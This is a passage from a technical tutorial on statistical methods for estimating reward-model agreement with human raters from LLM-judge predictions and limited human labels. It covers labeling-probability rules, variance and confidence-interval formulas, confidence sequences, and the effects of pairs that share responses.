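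The rule needs one adjustment. Wang and colleagues derive it for the unnormalized estimator but run their procedure with the normalized one, which absorbs any error that all items share. A short calculation shows that, for the normalized estimator, the evaluator should subtract the average of $h_1 - h_1^\mu$ before squaring. The adjustment hardly matters if the judge-only estimate is nearly right. But if the judge understates every item's share by 25 points, the original rule treats the whole pool as badly predicted, even though the normalized estimator already absorbs that error.

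The rule also assumes that every pair in the pool counts. If only pairs from the same prompt count, it is better to label all of a prompt's items together, because sampling items independently at 5% gives human ratings to both items in only 1 pair in 400.

### From pilot labels to a sample

The evaluator doesn't know $s(x)$ and has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues' procedure for rated items does this with a small set of pilot labels:

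1. Collect human ratings for a random sample of items.
2. For each of these items, calculate the share of the other pilot items on which the human ratings and reward scores agree about the order. Calculate the same share from the judge's ratings.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the absolute difference between the two shares from the item's known features, and apply it to the whole pool. Call the result $V(x)$.
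4. Rescale $V$ so that the probabilities add up to the labeling budget.
5. Mix these probabilities with equal ones, giving the first a weight of 0.7:

$$\pi_i = 0.7\,\frac{n_b V(x_i)}{\sum_j V(x_j)} + 0.3\,\frac{n_b}{N}.$$

6. Make a separate random draw for each item with its own probability, and collect human ratings of the selected items.

For pairwise choices, the evaluator can replace the shares in steps 2 and 3 with the squared error $(A_i - \hat A_i)^2$ and take the square root of the regression's prediction. Regressing on absolute errors instead would gain nothing if the judge's probabilities are accurate, because its mean absolute error is then $2p(1-p)$, which leads to the fourth row of the table. An evaluator with no pilot labels can start from the reward model's score gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with equal scores should have nearly four times the labeling probability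 of a pair with a gap of 4.

A pilot can require many labels. On their medical data, Wang and colleagues used 760 labeled cases to build the predictor and the labeling rule, while the largest labeling budget they tested was 304. If an evaluator in the easy-and-hard example used 200 of 500 labels for a pilot and included them in the final estimate, the gain over equal probabilities would fall from 16% to about 10%. Old labels from a similar test or predictions from a second language model can replace the pilot labels. On their political news data, Wang and colleagues estimated $V$ from GPT-4's predictions.

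Wang and colleagues trained the predictor on one half of the pilot and estimated the projections on the other, so that no label was used for both. This split is unnecessary for a ready-made judge with an untuned prompt. A warning sign of reuse is that the average error on the new human labels, weighted by $1/\pi$, is larger than on the pilot.

An overconfident judge does more damage. Suppose the judge in the easy-and-hard example predicts 99.9% agreement on the easy pairs, when the true figure is 95%. Under the square-root rule, humans then label only 1.3% of the easy pairs and 20% of the hard ones. In a pool of 10,000, they label about 103 easy pairs and disagree with the reward model on about five. Each of those disagreements stands for 78 pairs and lowers the estimate by 0.8 points, so a sample that happens to contain eight gives an estimate about 4 points lower than one that contains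 three. The variance per label rises to 0.168, and 500 labels give only as much precision as 315 chosen uniformly at random.

This problem shows in the labels, which contain five disagreements among those 103 pairs, where the judge's figures imply 0.1. A more general check is to leave out each human label in turn and see how much the estimate changes.

Mixing in equal probabilities limits the harm. With a weight of 0.7 on the overconfident rule, the variance per label falls from 0.168 to 0.099, slightly better than having no judge. When the judge is accurate, the same mixing only raises the variance from 0.074 to 0.075. No probability can fall below $0.3\,n_b/N$, so in a large pool the variance can never exceed about 3.3 times that of equal probabilities. (Readers who compare the papers should know that both call the mixing weight $\tau$, but Wang and colleagues apply it to the uncertainty-based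 rule and Zrnic and Candès to the equal probabilities.)

Labeling only the 500 most uncertain pairs, instead of drawing pairs at random, can bias the estimate. With the overconfident judge, all 500 would be hard pairs, so no human labels would correct the judge's 99.9% figure for the easy ones. The estimate would be 3.9 points too high on average, and no check on the collected labels could reveal the error.

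The evaluator also has to save each probability before the labels come in, and use that number in the correction even if the rule changes later. The evaluator can also use the saved probabilities to check for skipped or replaced pairs, because the labeled pairs' weights, $1/\pi$, should add up to roughly the size of the pool. In the easy-and-hard example with 10,000 pairs, the total has a standard deviation of about 460. If raters skipped a fifth of the hard pairs, the total would fall by 400, which could easily be chance. Among the 2,000 hard pairs alone, the standard deviation is 142, so the same shortfall is nearly three standard deviations. It therefore helps to run this test separately for each kind of pair.

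Human labels often arrive in batches, so the evaluator can use each batch to improve the rule for choosing which pairs to label next. Zrnic and Candès show that the estimate remains valid if each pair's prediction and labeling probability depend only on labels collected earlier.

### Hedging against a bad score

A fixed weight of 0.7 is a guess. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) let the data decide how far to trust the uncertainty score. They draw a path from the uncertainty-based probabilities to equal ones, with the same expected number of labels at every point, and look for the point with the lowest estimated variance. Their preferred path is geometric:

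$$\pi^{(\rho)} \propto \pi^{1-\rho}, \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ leaves the original rule unchanged, and setting $\rho = 1$ makes all probabilities equal. Setting $\rho = 1/2$ takes the square root of the score, which suits scores that don't already include a square root. For the last row of the table, this lowers the variance per label from 0.106 to 0.075.

Choosing $\rho$ requires an estimate $\hat e^2(x)$ of the squared error, which can also be wrong. If the original probabilities came from the same estimate, the search will always pick $\rho = 0$, since by that estimate they are already the best. The researchers therefore minimize the worst case over all errors in $\hat e^2$ up to a total size $c$, which amounts to minimizing

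$$\sum_i \frac{\hat e^2(x_i)}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{\big(\pi_i^{(\rho)}\big)^2}}.$$

The second term penalizes tiny probabilities, and a larger $c$ pushes the rule toward equal ones. The researchers set $c$ by cross-validation.

They tested the method on a survey about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 US election. With few labels for estimating the errors, the ordinary uncertainty-based rule was much noisier than equal probabilities, and it became better only as those labels accumulated. The robust version did at least as well as both throughout. It also performed well in three text-labeling tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence, where the ordinary rule often gave wide intervals. These tasks are the most similar to using a language-model judge. The guarantee holds only in large samples and assumes that the evaluator finds the best $\rho$.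 The researchers warn that a badly chosen $c$ can put the rule too close to equal probabilities or too far from them.

Wang and colleagues mention balanced sampling as another refinement. With independent draws, the labeled sample may contain too many coding pairs or too few hard ones. A balanced sample is drawn so that its weighted totals match the pool's on features the evaluator already knows. The simplest version fixes the number of labels in each group and corrects each group separately. If the judge is 25 points too low on easy pairs, this removes the $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ that the bias would otherwise add to those pairs' squared error of 0.0475. But the draws are no longer independent, so for rated items the chance of labeling both members of a pair is not exactly $\pi_i\pi_j$, and the evaluator has to calculate it from the sampling design.

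### Labels with different prices

So far the budget has been a number of human labels, as if judge labels were free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, fix the total cost instead and ask how many pairs to judge as well as how many to send to humans. If a judge label costs $c_g$ and a human label costs $c_h$, the best single labeling probability is

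$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{E}[s]}{\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{E}[s]}}.$$

If $\mathrm{E}[s]$ is at least $c_h/(c_h + c_g)$ of $\mathrm{Var}(A)$, the judge isn't worth its price, and humans should label everything.

In the easy-and-hard example, if a judge label costs one cent and a human label costs one dollar, the best share of judged pairs to send to humans under the formula is 21%. A budget of $500 then covers about 2,280 judged pairs and 477 human labels, for a standard error of 1.37 points. Spending the whole budget on 500 human labels, with no judge, gives 1.45 points. Judging a full pool of 10,000 pairs would cost $100 and leave enough for 400 human labels, which gives 1.47 points, slightly worse than using no judge. If human labels cost $10 each, the best share falls to 7%, and judging a large pool makes more sense.

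Their rule for unequal probabilities combines this calculation with the square-root rule and handles the cap at 1 exactly. They tested it by estimating GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 in Arena comparisons. It reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone. However, the expensive rater was a panel of Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one was a smaller Google model trained to imitate them, which is easier than predicting people. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, unequal probabilities improved only slightly on the best single probability. A version given the judge's true errors often did much better, so the weak point was the estimate of where the judge was unreliable. They also note that yes-or-no labels limit the possible gain, because an accurate judge's errors vary little.

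Human labels can differ in price too, since a pair of long proofs takes more time to judge than a pair of short answers. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, include this in their method for ranking language models, DMLRank. Their rule raises the labeling probability for comparisons on which people are likely to disagree and for those with a strong influence on the ranking scores, and lowers it for expensive ones. It also sets a minimum probability. The same reasoning applied to an agreement rate that gives pair $i$ weight $w_i$ leads to

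$$\pi_i \propto w_i\sqrt{\frac{s(x_i)}{c_i}},$$

where $c_i$ is the price of the human label. A pair that costs four times as much gets half the probability, and a pair from a domain with double weight gets twice the probability. DMLRank uses only the variance of human choices where this formula has $s$. That is enough if the predicted probabilities are right, but a biased judge adds its squared bias to the error.

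The evidence for DMLRank's labeling rule is weak. In simulations, the rule reduced the mean squared error of three kinds of ranking score by about 4%, 8% and 15% compared with random labeling, but the confidence intervals over 50 runs overlapped in every case.

An evaluator may also be able to buy different kinds of human label. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between full labels and cheaper preferences, in which a person sees two AI-generated labels and says which is closer to the truth. In a reward-model test, two AI judges might rate a response 3 and 5, and a person could either rate it from scratch or say which judge was closer. These preferences compare two predicted ratings of one response, whereas most reward-model tests use choices between two responses. The method estimates the variance from an initial set of full labels, then searches numerically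 for each item's probabilities of getting a full label, a preference or neither.

Some full labels are always necessary, because preferences alone can't remove the bias. Preferences are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. The theory also assumes that a person's preference follows exactly from the rating that person would have given, though real raters are less consistent. Dong and colleagues tested the method on the politeness of online requests, but they constructed the preferences from existing human scores, which made the assumption true automatically.

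## Computing the confidence interval and checking it

Unequal labeling probabilities make the standard error harder to compute, because a few heavily weighted labels can move the estimate a long way. For pairwise choices the calculation is still short. Each pair in the pool gets the value

$$d_i = \hat A_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\big(A_i - \hat A_i\big).$$

The estimate is the average of these $N$ values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt N$. A pair's value is 0 or 1 if no human labeled it or if the human confirmed the judge's prediction. With a labeling probability of 5%, the value is 20 if the judge predicted disagreement but the human agreed with the reward model, and −19 if the judge made the opposite mistake. These rare large values account for most of the standard error. Zrnic and Candès proved that the resulting interval has the stated coverage in large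 samples.

### The limit theorem for rated items

Rated items need more care because each human rating enters many pairs. Let $g_i = h_1(Y_i) - h_1^\mu(\hat Y_i)$ be the residual of item $i$, meaning its true share of pairs in agreement minus the share computed from predicted ratings. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the pool grows,

$$\sqrt N\,\big(U_{\text{AIPW}} - \theta\big) \to \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma^2 = 4\,\mathrm{Var}\Big(h_1^\mu(\hat Y_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,g_i\Big).$$

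The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of $\sigma$.

The theorem requires that the items are i.i.d., but responses to the same prompt usually are not. It also requires $\zeta_1 > 0$, so that the sum over items dominates the error.

The theorem also requires every labeling probability to stay above some fixed positive number as the pool grows. Mixing in equal probabilities gives a minimum of $0.3\,n_b/N$, which meets this condition only if the budget grows in proportion to the pool. An evaluator who keeps 500 labels while expanding the pool from 10,000 items to a million therefore moves away from the theorem's assumptions. For equal probabilities, Kim and colleagues give a limit theorem that requires a large number of human labels but places no condition on the size of the unlabeled pool.

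Finally, the largest gap between the learned labeling probabilities and their limits must shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. A regression fitted to a small pilot can meet this condition because the limit in the theorem is the rule that the same score $V$ would give if the evaluator knew its population average. If $V$ comes from a separate pilot and then stays fixed, only that average remains to be estimated, and the pool average converges to it fast enough. A poor $V$ makes the interval wider but still valid.

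### Two sources of variance

The variance $\sigma^2$ splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = 4\Big(\zeta_1 + \mathrm{E}\Big[g_i^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

The term $\zeta_1$ measures the spread between items, which would remain even if people rated the whole pool. The other term is the labeling variance, which comes from people rating only part of the pool.

The earlier example has 500 ratings from 10,000 items, equal labeling probabilities, $\zeta_1 = 0.02$ and a correlation of 0.6 between true and predicted shares. If the judge-only estimate is right on average, the residuals have a variance of 0.0128. The labeling variance is $19 \times 0.0128 = 0.243$, about 92% of the total of 0.263. The standard error is $2\sqrt{0.263/10{,}000} = 0.0103$, which gives a 95% interval of ±2.0 points.

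An evaluator who wants the agreement rate of this particular pool should leave out $\zeta_1$. Leaving it out barely changes the interval here, but with 500 ratings from only 1,000 items, it would shrink the interval from ±2.2 points to ±1.4.

Both terms must be estimated from the rated items, weighted by $w_i = \xi_i/\pi_i$. To estimate the spread between items, Wang and colleagues subtract the square of the weighted mean of $h_1$ from the weighted mean of $h_1^2$, dividing both weighted sums by $N$. This is correct in large samples but can be inaccurate when the weights don't add up to $N$. In the 10,000-item example, the sum of the weights typically differs from $N$ by 4.4%. If it is 4.4% too high, the estimate of $\zeta_1$ is −0.003 instead of 0.02. The effect on the total is small here because labeling variance makes up most of it. But with half of 1,000 items rated, the typical error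 would be 0.016 in a total of 0.033. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ removes the problem.

The evaluator also has to estimate the residuals, since the true shares are unknown. A simple choice is the weighted average error over the other rated items:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} w_j\,[h(i,j) - \hat h(i,j)]}{\sum_{j \ne i} w_j}.$$

### Centering the residuals

The theorem and the variance formula, like the labeling rule, apply to the unnormalized estimator. For the normalized estimator, Wang and colleagues prove only that the bias vanishes, and the standard error needs a different formula.

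Let $\delta$ be the average residual, which is also the average correction: the true agreement rate minus the judge-only rate. The normalized correction is a ratio of two sums over pairs. After dividing each by the number of pairs, the numerator and denominator are, to first order,

$$\delta + \frac{2}{N}\sum_i (w_i g_i - \delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + \frac{2}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1).$$

Dividing one by the other and dropping products of small terms gives $\delta + \frac{2}{N}\sum_i w_i(g_i - \delta)$. If $\theta^\mu$ is the judge-only rate in the population, the whole estimator is

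$$U_{\text{norm}} - \theta \approx \frac{2}{N}\sum_i \Big[h_1^\mu(\hat Y_i) - \theta^\mu + w_i\,(g_i - \delta)\Big],$$

and its variance is

$$\frac{4}{N}\Big(\zeta_1 + \mathrm{E}\Big[(g_i - \delta)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

The only change is to subtract $\delta$ from each residual before squaring. When the labeling probabilities are equal, skipping this subtraction adds $\delta^2(1/\pi - 1)$ to the labeling variance. The table shows the effect in the 500-rating example as the judge-only estimate moves further from the truth.

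| Error of the judge-only estimate | 95% interval, centered residuals | 95% interval, uncentered residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | ±2.0 | ±2.0 |
| 5 points | ±2.0 | ±2.2 |
| 10 points | ±2.0 | ±2.6 |
| 25 points | ±2.0 | ±4.7 |

The 500 human ratings alone would give an interval of ±2.5 points. With a 10-point judge error, an evaluator using the uncentered formula would conclude that the judge had made the estimate worse, when it had narrowed the interval by about a fifth.

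Centering matters much less for pairwise choices than for item averages. For a pairwise choice, the error $A_i - \hat A_i$ is −1, 0 or 1, so its mean square is the share of pairs that the judge got wrong. If that share is 40% and the average correction is 25 percentage points, leaving out the centering makes the interval only 9% too wide. An item's residual is an average over many pairs, so it varies less, and a constant error makes up more of its mean square.

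When labeling probabilities are unequal, the uncentered interval can also be too narrow. Suppose the judge predicts the right share for half the items and a share 20 points too low for the other half, so $\delta$ is 10 points. Wang and colleagues' rule gives the well-predicted items a labeling probability of 1.5% and the others 8.5%. The normalized estimator subtracts 10 points from every residual, so the well-predicted items, which have weights of 67, end up with residuals of −10 points. The uncentered formula leaves out this error. Its standard error is 0.0097 and the correct one is 0.0127, so a 95% interval based on the uncentered formula would cover the true rate only about 87% of the time.

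In this example the centered residuals are the same size for every item, so the normalized estimator works best when every item has the same probability of being labeled, which would reduce the standard error to 0.0092. This is the adjustment described earlier for the labeling rule, and it has to be made in both places.

### Leaving out one item at a time

The jackknife gives a standard error without any of these formulas. It removes each item in turn, recomputes the estimate, and measures how much the results vary. Let $P$ be the sum of the predicted kernel over all pairs, $S$ the weighted sum of the errors, and $D$ the sum of the pair weights. Let $P_i$, $S_i$ and $D_i$ be the parts of these sums that involve item $i$. Without item $i$, the normalized estimate is

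$$U_{(-i)} = \frac{P - P_i}{\binom{N-1}{2}} + \frac{S - S_i}{D - D_i},$$

and the squared standard error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(U_{(-i)} - \bar U\big)^2,$$

where $\bar U$ is the average of the $U_{(-i)}$. Unrated items have $S_i = D_i = 0$ but still count, because removing them changes the plug-in average. The ratio $(S - S_i)/(D - D_i)$ centers the residuals automatically, so a large gap between this standard error and the formula usually points to a missing $\delta$ or to one very influential item.

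Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Wang and colleagues found that the plug-in average for the Gini index on 80,000 items took ten seconds to compute directly and about 0.006 seconds with a method based on sorting. Similar sorting methods exist for counting the pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

The evaluator can instead compute the interval with the bootstrap. This means drawing $N$ items from the pool with replacement, keeping each item's labeling probability and its rating, if it has one, then recomputing the estimate, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which can be longer on one side of the estimate than the other. The evaluator should skip pairs made of two copies of the same item, since these always tie. With only 20 rated items, they would make up about 5% of the rated pairs.

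### Why small budgets are risky

All of these methods rely on the rated items to represent the rest of the pool. With equal sampling probabilities, each rated pair has a weight of $(N/n_b)^2$, which is 400 for 500 ratings from 10,000 items and 40,000 for 50 ratings. If both items in a pair have the minimum probability of $0.3\,n_b/N$, the weight is about 11 times as large, so a few such pairs can dominate the correction.

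The first-order formula also omits the remainder of the Hoeffding decomposition. Suppose the judge misorders 30% of pairs, with errors split equally between the two directions, and the residual variance is 0.0128. The remainder then adds 2% to the variance of the correction with 500 ratings, 22% with 50 and 56% with 20. Noise in the estimated residuals inflates the reported variance, which partly offsets the omission, but with 20 ratings the reported variance is itself unreliable.

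The usual normal interval is unreliable when the agreement rate is near 0 or 1, even without a judge. If the true rate is 95% and humans label 40 random pairs, there is a 13% chance that every human label agrees with the reward model. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%. Across all such samples, it covers the true rate 87% of the time. The Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate, covers it 95% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), usually understates the uncertainty in small evaluations, often by a lot.

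An accurate judge can make the problem worse, because the correction depends on finding its mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of 10,000 pairs, always by missing an agreement, and humans label 100 pairs at random. In 13% of such samples, the humans find no mistakes, so the correction is zero and the reported interval extends only 0.9 points on either side of an estimate that is about 2 points too low. The number of judge errors among the human labels is therefore worth reporting. Even with ten expected errors, all in the same direction, the interval contains the true rate only about 93% of the time.

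Tuning the weight $\lambda$ on a small sample has a cost as well. In large samples the tuned estimate is never less precise than human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee fails in small ones. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between predicted and human labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n_b - 2}$. The threshold follows from the variance of the tuned estimate with a very large pool, which is

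$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n_b}\,(1 - \rho^2)\,\frac{n_b - 2}{n_b - 3},$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the human labels. The last factor is the price of estimating $\lambda$. With 20 labels the correlation has to be above 0.24, and with 100 labels above 0.10, so this matters mainly for weak judges.

A predictor trained on the evaluator's own labels adds another source of error. Kim and colleagues derive bounds on how far the estimate's distribution can be from normal. With cross-fitting, the bound depends on how well the predictor performs. If the evaluator trains the predictor on separate labels, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, however bad the predictions are. However, the training labels then no longer contribute to the estimate.

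Several hundred labels are usually enough for a reliable confidence interval when the agreement rate is not close to 0% or 100%. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of choosing and using human labels on simulated data with a true rate of 50%. With about 500 labels from 10,000 cases, the 95% intervals covered the true rate in 94.2% to 95.0% of 500 repetitions. Those results are for simple averages, and estimates that give rated items very unequal weights may need more labels.

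### Testing coverage on labeled data

The best check is to run the whole procedure many times on data that humans have already labeled in full, so that the agreement rate is known. This data could come from an older test of a similar reward model.

1. Compute the agreement rate of the labeled set, and treat it as the truth.
2. Draw a pool of the planned size from the set, with replacement, and hide the human labels.
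3. Run every step of the planned procedure, including the pilot, the labeling rule, any tuning and the interval.
4. Record the interval's width, whether it contains the truth, and on which side it misses.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times for each budget under consideration.

With 1,000 repetitions, the measured coverage has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a result between about 93.6% and 96.4% is consistent with 95%. The intervals that miss the true value should fall about equally above and below it. If nearly all of them fall on one side, the estimate is probably biased or its distribution is skewed. Running the same draws with human labels alone shows whether the judge is worth using.

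Drawing with replacement creates copies, so a pool of 10,000 drawn from 1,000 labeled items contains each item about ten times. For rated items, the evaluator should leave out pairs made of two copies of the same item, as in the bootstrap. If the procedure uses cross-fitting, the evaluator should put all copies of an item in the same group. Otherwise, the simulated intervals will look better than real ones would.

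Zrnic and Candès, as well as Wang and colleagues, used a simpler design in their coverage experiments. They kept the data fixed and redrew only the decisions about what to label, which tests the interval for a fixed pool. An interval that includes the spread between items is too wide for this test, and the extra width can hide a mistake in the labeling variance. With 500 ratings from 10,000 items, a correct 95% population interval would contain the pool's true value about 96% of the time. With 500 from 1,000, it would do so 99.8% of the time, and even an interval that left out a large part of the labeling variance could pass.

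A simulation can only reproduce problems that exist in the labeled set. If the new responses come from a stronger language model and the judge makes different mistakes on them, good coverage on the old data is only weak evidence of good coverage on the new responses.

### Stopping early

Recomputing the interval after each batch of labels and stopping once the result looks clear makes a wrong conclusion more likely. The 95% applies to an interval computed once, at a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. Suppose the true agreement rate is 70% and an evaluator wants to show that it differs from 70%. If the evaluator computes the interval once, it has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 70%. The chance that at least one interval does so rises to about 19% with ten equally spaced checks and about 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps adding labels and checking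 indefinitely.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough does less harm, because the width depends mainly on the number of labels. It still carries some risk, because the interval is also narrow when the labels happen to contain few of the judge's mistakes.

A confidence sequence lets the evaluator check the results as often as they like and stop collecting labels for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one after each new label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true agreement rate.

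One way to build such a sequence is to imagine betting against each possible value of the rate. To test an agreement rate of 50%, a gambler starts with one dollar, which is multiplied by 1.2 each time a human label agrees with the reward model and by 0.8 each time one disagrees. If the true rate is 50%, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler's expected fortune stays at one dollar. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 72%, the fortune typically grows by about 7% per label and passes 20 dollars after about 44 labels, at which point the evaluator can rule out 50%. The confidence sequence consists of all the rates not yet ruled out.

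For predicted labels, the bet is on the values $d_t$ from the start of this section, taken in order of arrival. Against a candidate rate $\mu$, each one multiplies the fortune by

$$1 + \beta\,(d_t - \mu),$$

where the gambler sets $\beta$ before seeing the result. Zrnic and Candès point out that this works even if the judge and the labeling rule change as labels come in, because each $d_t$ still has the right mean given everything that came before. The multiplier must never go below zero, which limits the size of the bets. If labeling probabilities can be as low as 5%, a single $d_t$ can be −19, so $\beta$ can't be much above 1/20. A low minimum probability therefore makes the sequence slow to narrow.

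The same construction can produce a single interval for a fixed budget, with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. When Zrnic and Candès tried this on survey data, the intervals contained the true value more often than the stated 90%, so they were wider than necessary.

Gao and colleagues applied betting to a problem very close to evaluating a reward model. They estimated how often a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picks the same response as Arena's human voters. The judge's pick corresponds to the response that a reward model scores higher. Three cheaper language models supplied predictions for each comparison. The comparisons came in a stream drawn from 10,000, and the budget allowed human labels for about a fifth of the stream.

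The AAELI method starts by sending comparisons to humans with equal probability until it has about 30 labels. After that, a random forest uses the cheap models' stated probabilities to predict whether the human will agree with the judge and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The labeling probability is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the human outcome, with a minimum of 5%. Using only earlier data, the method also learns how much weight to give the predictions and how much constant error to subtract from them, which serves the same purpose as tuning $\lambda$ and centering the residuals. It then spreads the gambler's money over 1,001 bet sizes, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the best one.

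The true agreement rate was about 62%. To get an interval 10 points wide from end to end, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average, roughly 21% fewer than the 1,100 or so needed by the best competing method, which was based on the robust sampling of Li, Zrnic and Candès. At other widths, AAELI needed between 15% and 23% fewer labels. Only AAELI reached a width of 7 points within the budget, using about 1,970 labels. Every method's confidence sequences contained the true rate at every step in more than 95% of repetitions.

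The rival method was designed for fixed budgets, so Gao and colleagues had to add the betting step themselves. They set cautious limits on the bets, which may explain part of the gap. In a simulation where they labeled every comparison with the same probability, their way of using the labels needed 36% fewer of them than ordinary prediction-powered betting to reach an interval 7 points wide. Their labeling rule reduced the number of labels by only about 10% compared with equal probabilities, for an interval 6 points wide. Most of the benefit in that simulation therefore came from how the method used the labels rather than which comparisons it sent to humans.

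The freedom to stop at any time is expensive. For an agreement rate of 62%, the ordinary formula gives an interval 10 points wide from

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38}{0.05^2} \approx 362$$

random human labels, with no judge at all. AAELI used more than twice as many. The same cost shows in Gao and colleagues' simulations with a budget of about 2,000 labels, where the method's final interval was 5.4 points wide as part of a confidence sequence and 3.4 points wide as a single interval.

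An evaluator who needs to look at the results only a few times can use fewer labels by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the 5% error rate equally among them. With five planned looks, each interval has to be a 99% interval. Reaching a width of 10 points then takes about 625 random human labels without a judge, compared with 870 for a confidence sequence. This method relies on the normal approximation, so the first look shouldn't come too early. Confidence sequences make more sense when monitoring is continuous or the number of looks isn't known in advance.

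Gao and colleagues' guarantee applies to averages of i.i.d. units, such as separate pairwise choices, but not to pairs that reuse rated items. When a new item arrives, its expected agreement with an earlier item $i$ is $h_1(i)$, which generally differs from $\theta$, so the bets would no longer be fair and the gambler could expect to win money betting against the true rate. Using each rated item in only one pair makes the bets fair again, but in the earlier 72% example this would take about five times as many ratings to reach the same precision. If the target is agreement on responses to the same prompt, the evaluator can treat each prompt as one unit and bet on its average agreement, provided that the prompts are independent.

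## When pairs share responses, prompts or raters

Most of the intervals so far assume that every pair, or every rated item, is a separate draw from the population. Reward-model tests rarely meet this assumption because they usually contain several responses to each prompt, compare each response with several others, and rely on a small group of raters.

Evaluators may wrongly treat pairs that share a response as independent, even though one badly overrated response can cause errors in several pairs. The formulas based on the first-order projection $h_1$ account for this dependence. Evaluators may also wrongly treat responses as independent when they come in groups, such as four answers to one hard prompt. The item-based formulas don't account for dependence within these groups.

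### When overlap matters

Whether shared responses affect the interval depends on what people label and on whether the result describes a fixed pool or a population.

| | Fixed pool | Population |
|---|---|---|
| People choose between the responses in a pair | Overlap does no harm | Overlap matters, because pairs share randomly drawn responses |
| People rate single responses | Overlap matters, because pairs share the decision to label a response | Overlap matters for both reasons |

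Take direct choices on a fixed pool of $P$ pairs. Each pair $p$ has a fixed label $A_p$, and the evaluator decides independently whether to buy it. Only those decisions are random, so the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{p}(A_p - \hat A_p)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_p} - 1\Big).$$

There is no covariance term, because the decision to label A and B is independent of the decision to label A and C. Overlap is also harmless if the labels are random but each comes from a different rater. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) makes a similar assumption for contests such as tennis matches. It treats the players' strengths as fixed and the results as independent given those strengths, so one player can appear in many matches without complicating the variance.

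Ratings are different. The pairs A and B and A and C both need a rating of A, so they tend to enter the labeled sample together. If each response has labeling probability $\pi$, the weights of two pairs that share a response have covariance

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[\xi_A\,\xi_B\,\xi_C]}{\pi^4} - 1 = \frac{1}{\pi} - 1,$$

which is 19 at a labeling probability of 5%. In the earlier example with 500 ratings from 10,000 responses, people rate both members of about 125,000 pairs. If the judge misorders 30% of pairs, treating these as independent gives an interval of ±0.3 points for the fixed pool. The correct interval is ±1.9 points.

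*Motif Estimation via Subgraph Sampling* (Bhattacharya, Das and Mukherjee, 2020) studies this situation as a network problem. Two responses are linked if the rater and the reward model agree on their order, so the agreement rate is the share of possible links that exist. Rating a random sample of responses reveals only the links among them. The paper shows that the weighted count of these links approaches a normal distribution whenever its standardized fourth moment approaches 3, the normal value. The estimator doesn't use predicted labels.

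When the target is agreement over a population of responses, the sampling of responses adds variance too. Suppose people make direct choices on 500 pairs drawn at random from 200 independent responses to one prompt, with 72% agreement and $\zeta_1 = 0.02$. The average over these pairs is an incomplete U-statistic, which *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) recommends as a substitute for averaging over all pairs because it takes less computation. The 500 choices give a variance of $0.2016/500 = 0.00040$, or an interval of ±3.9 points for agreement on these 200 responses. For the population, the evaluator must add 0.00041 for having only 200 responses, which widens the interval to ±5.6 points. Collecting more choices on the same 200 responses cannot narrow it below ±4.0 points.

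### How badly the pair count misleads

Huang measured the damage in a model simple enough to calculate exactly. Each unit is 1 with probability one fifth and 0 otherwise, and a pair matches when its two values are equal. This is equivalent to the earlier example of padded responses, with 20% of responses padded, where the raters and the reward model agree on a pair exactly when both responses are padded or neither is. The true agreement rate is 68%.

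| Units | Pairs | Coverage, pairs treated as independent | Coverage, sharing allowed for | Coverage if pairs really were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 30.7% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 22.0% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| 160 | 12,720 | 15.7% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

All the intervals are nominal 95% intervals. The naive interval gets worse with more data because its width shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of units, while the real error shrinks only as 1/√n. With 160 units, the naive standard error is 0.4 points and the true one is 3.8. The last column applies the same naive formula to pairs that share nothing, which shows that sharing causes the failure.

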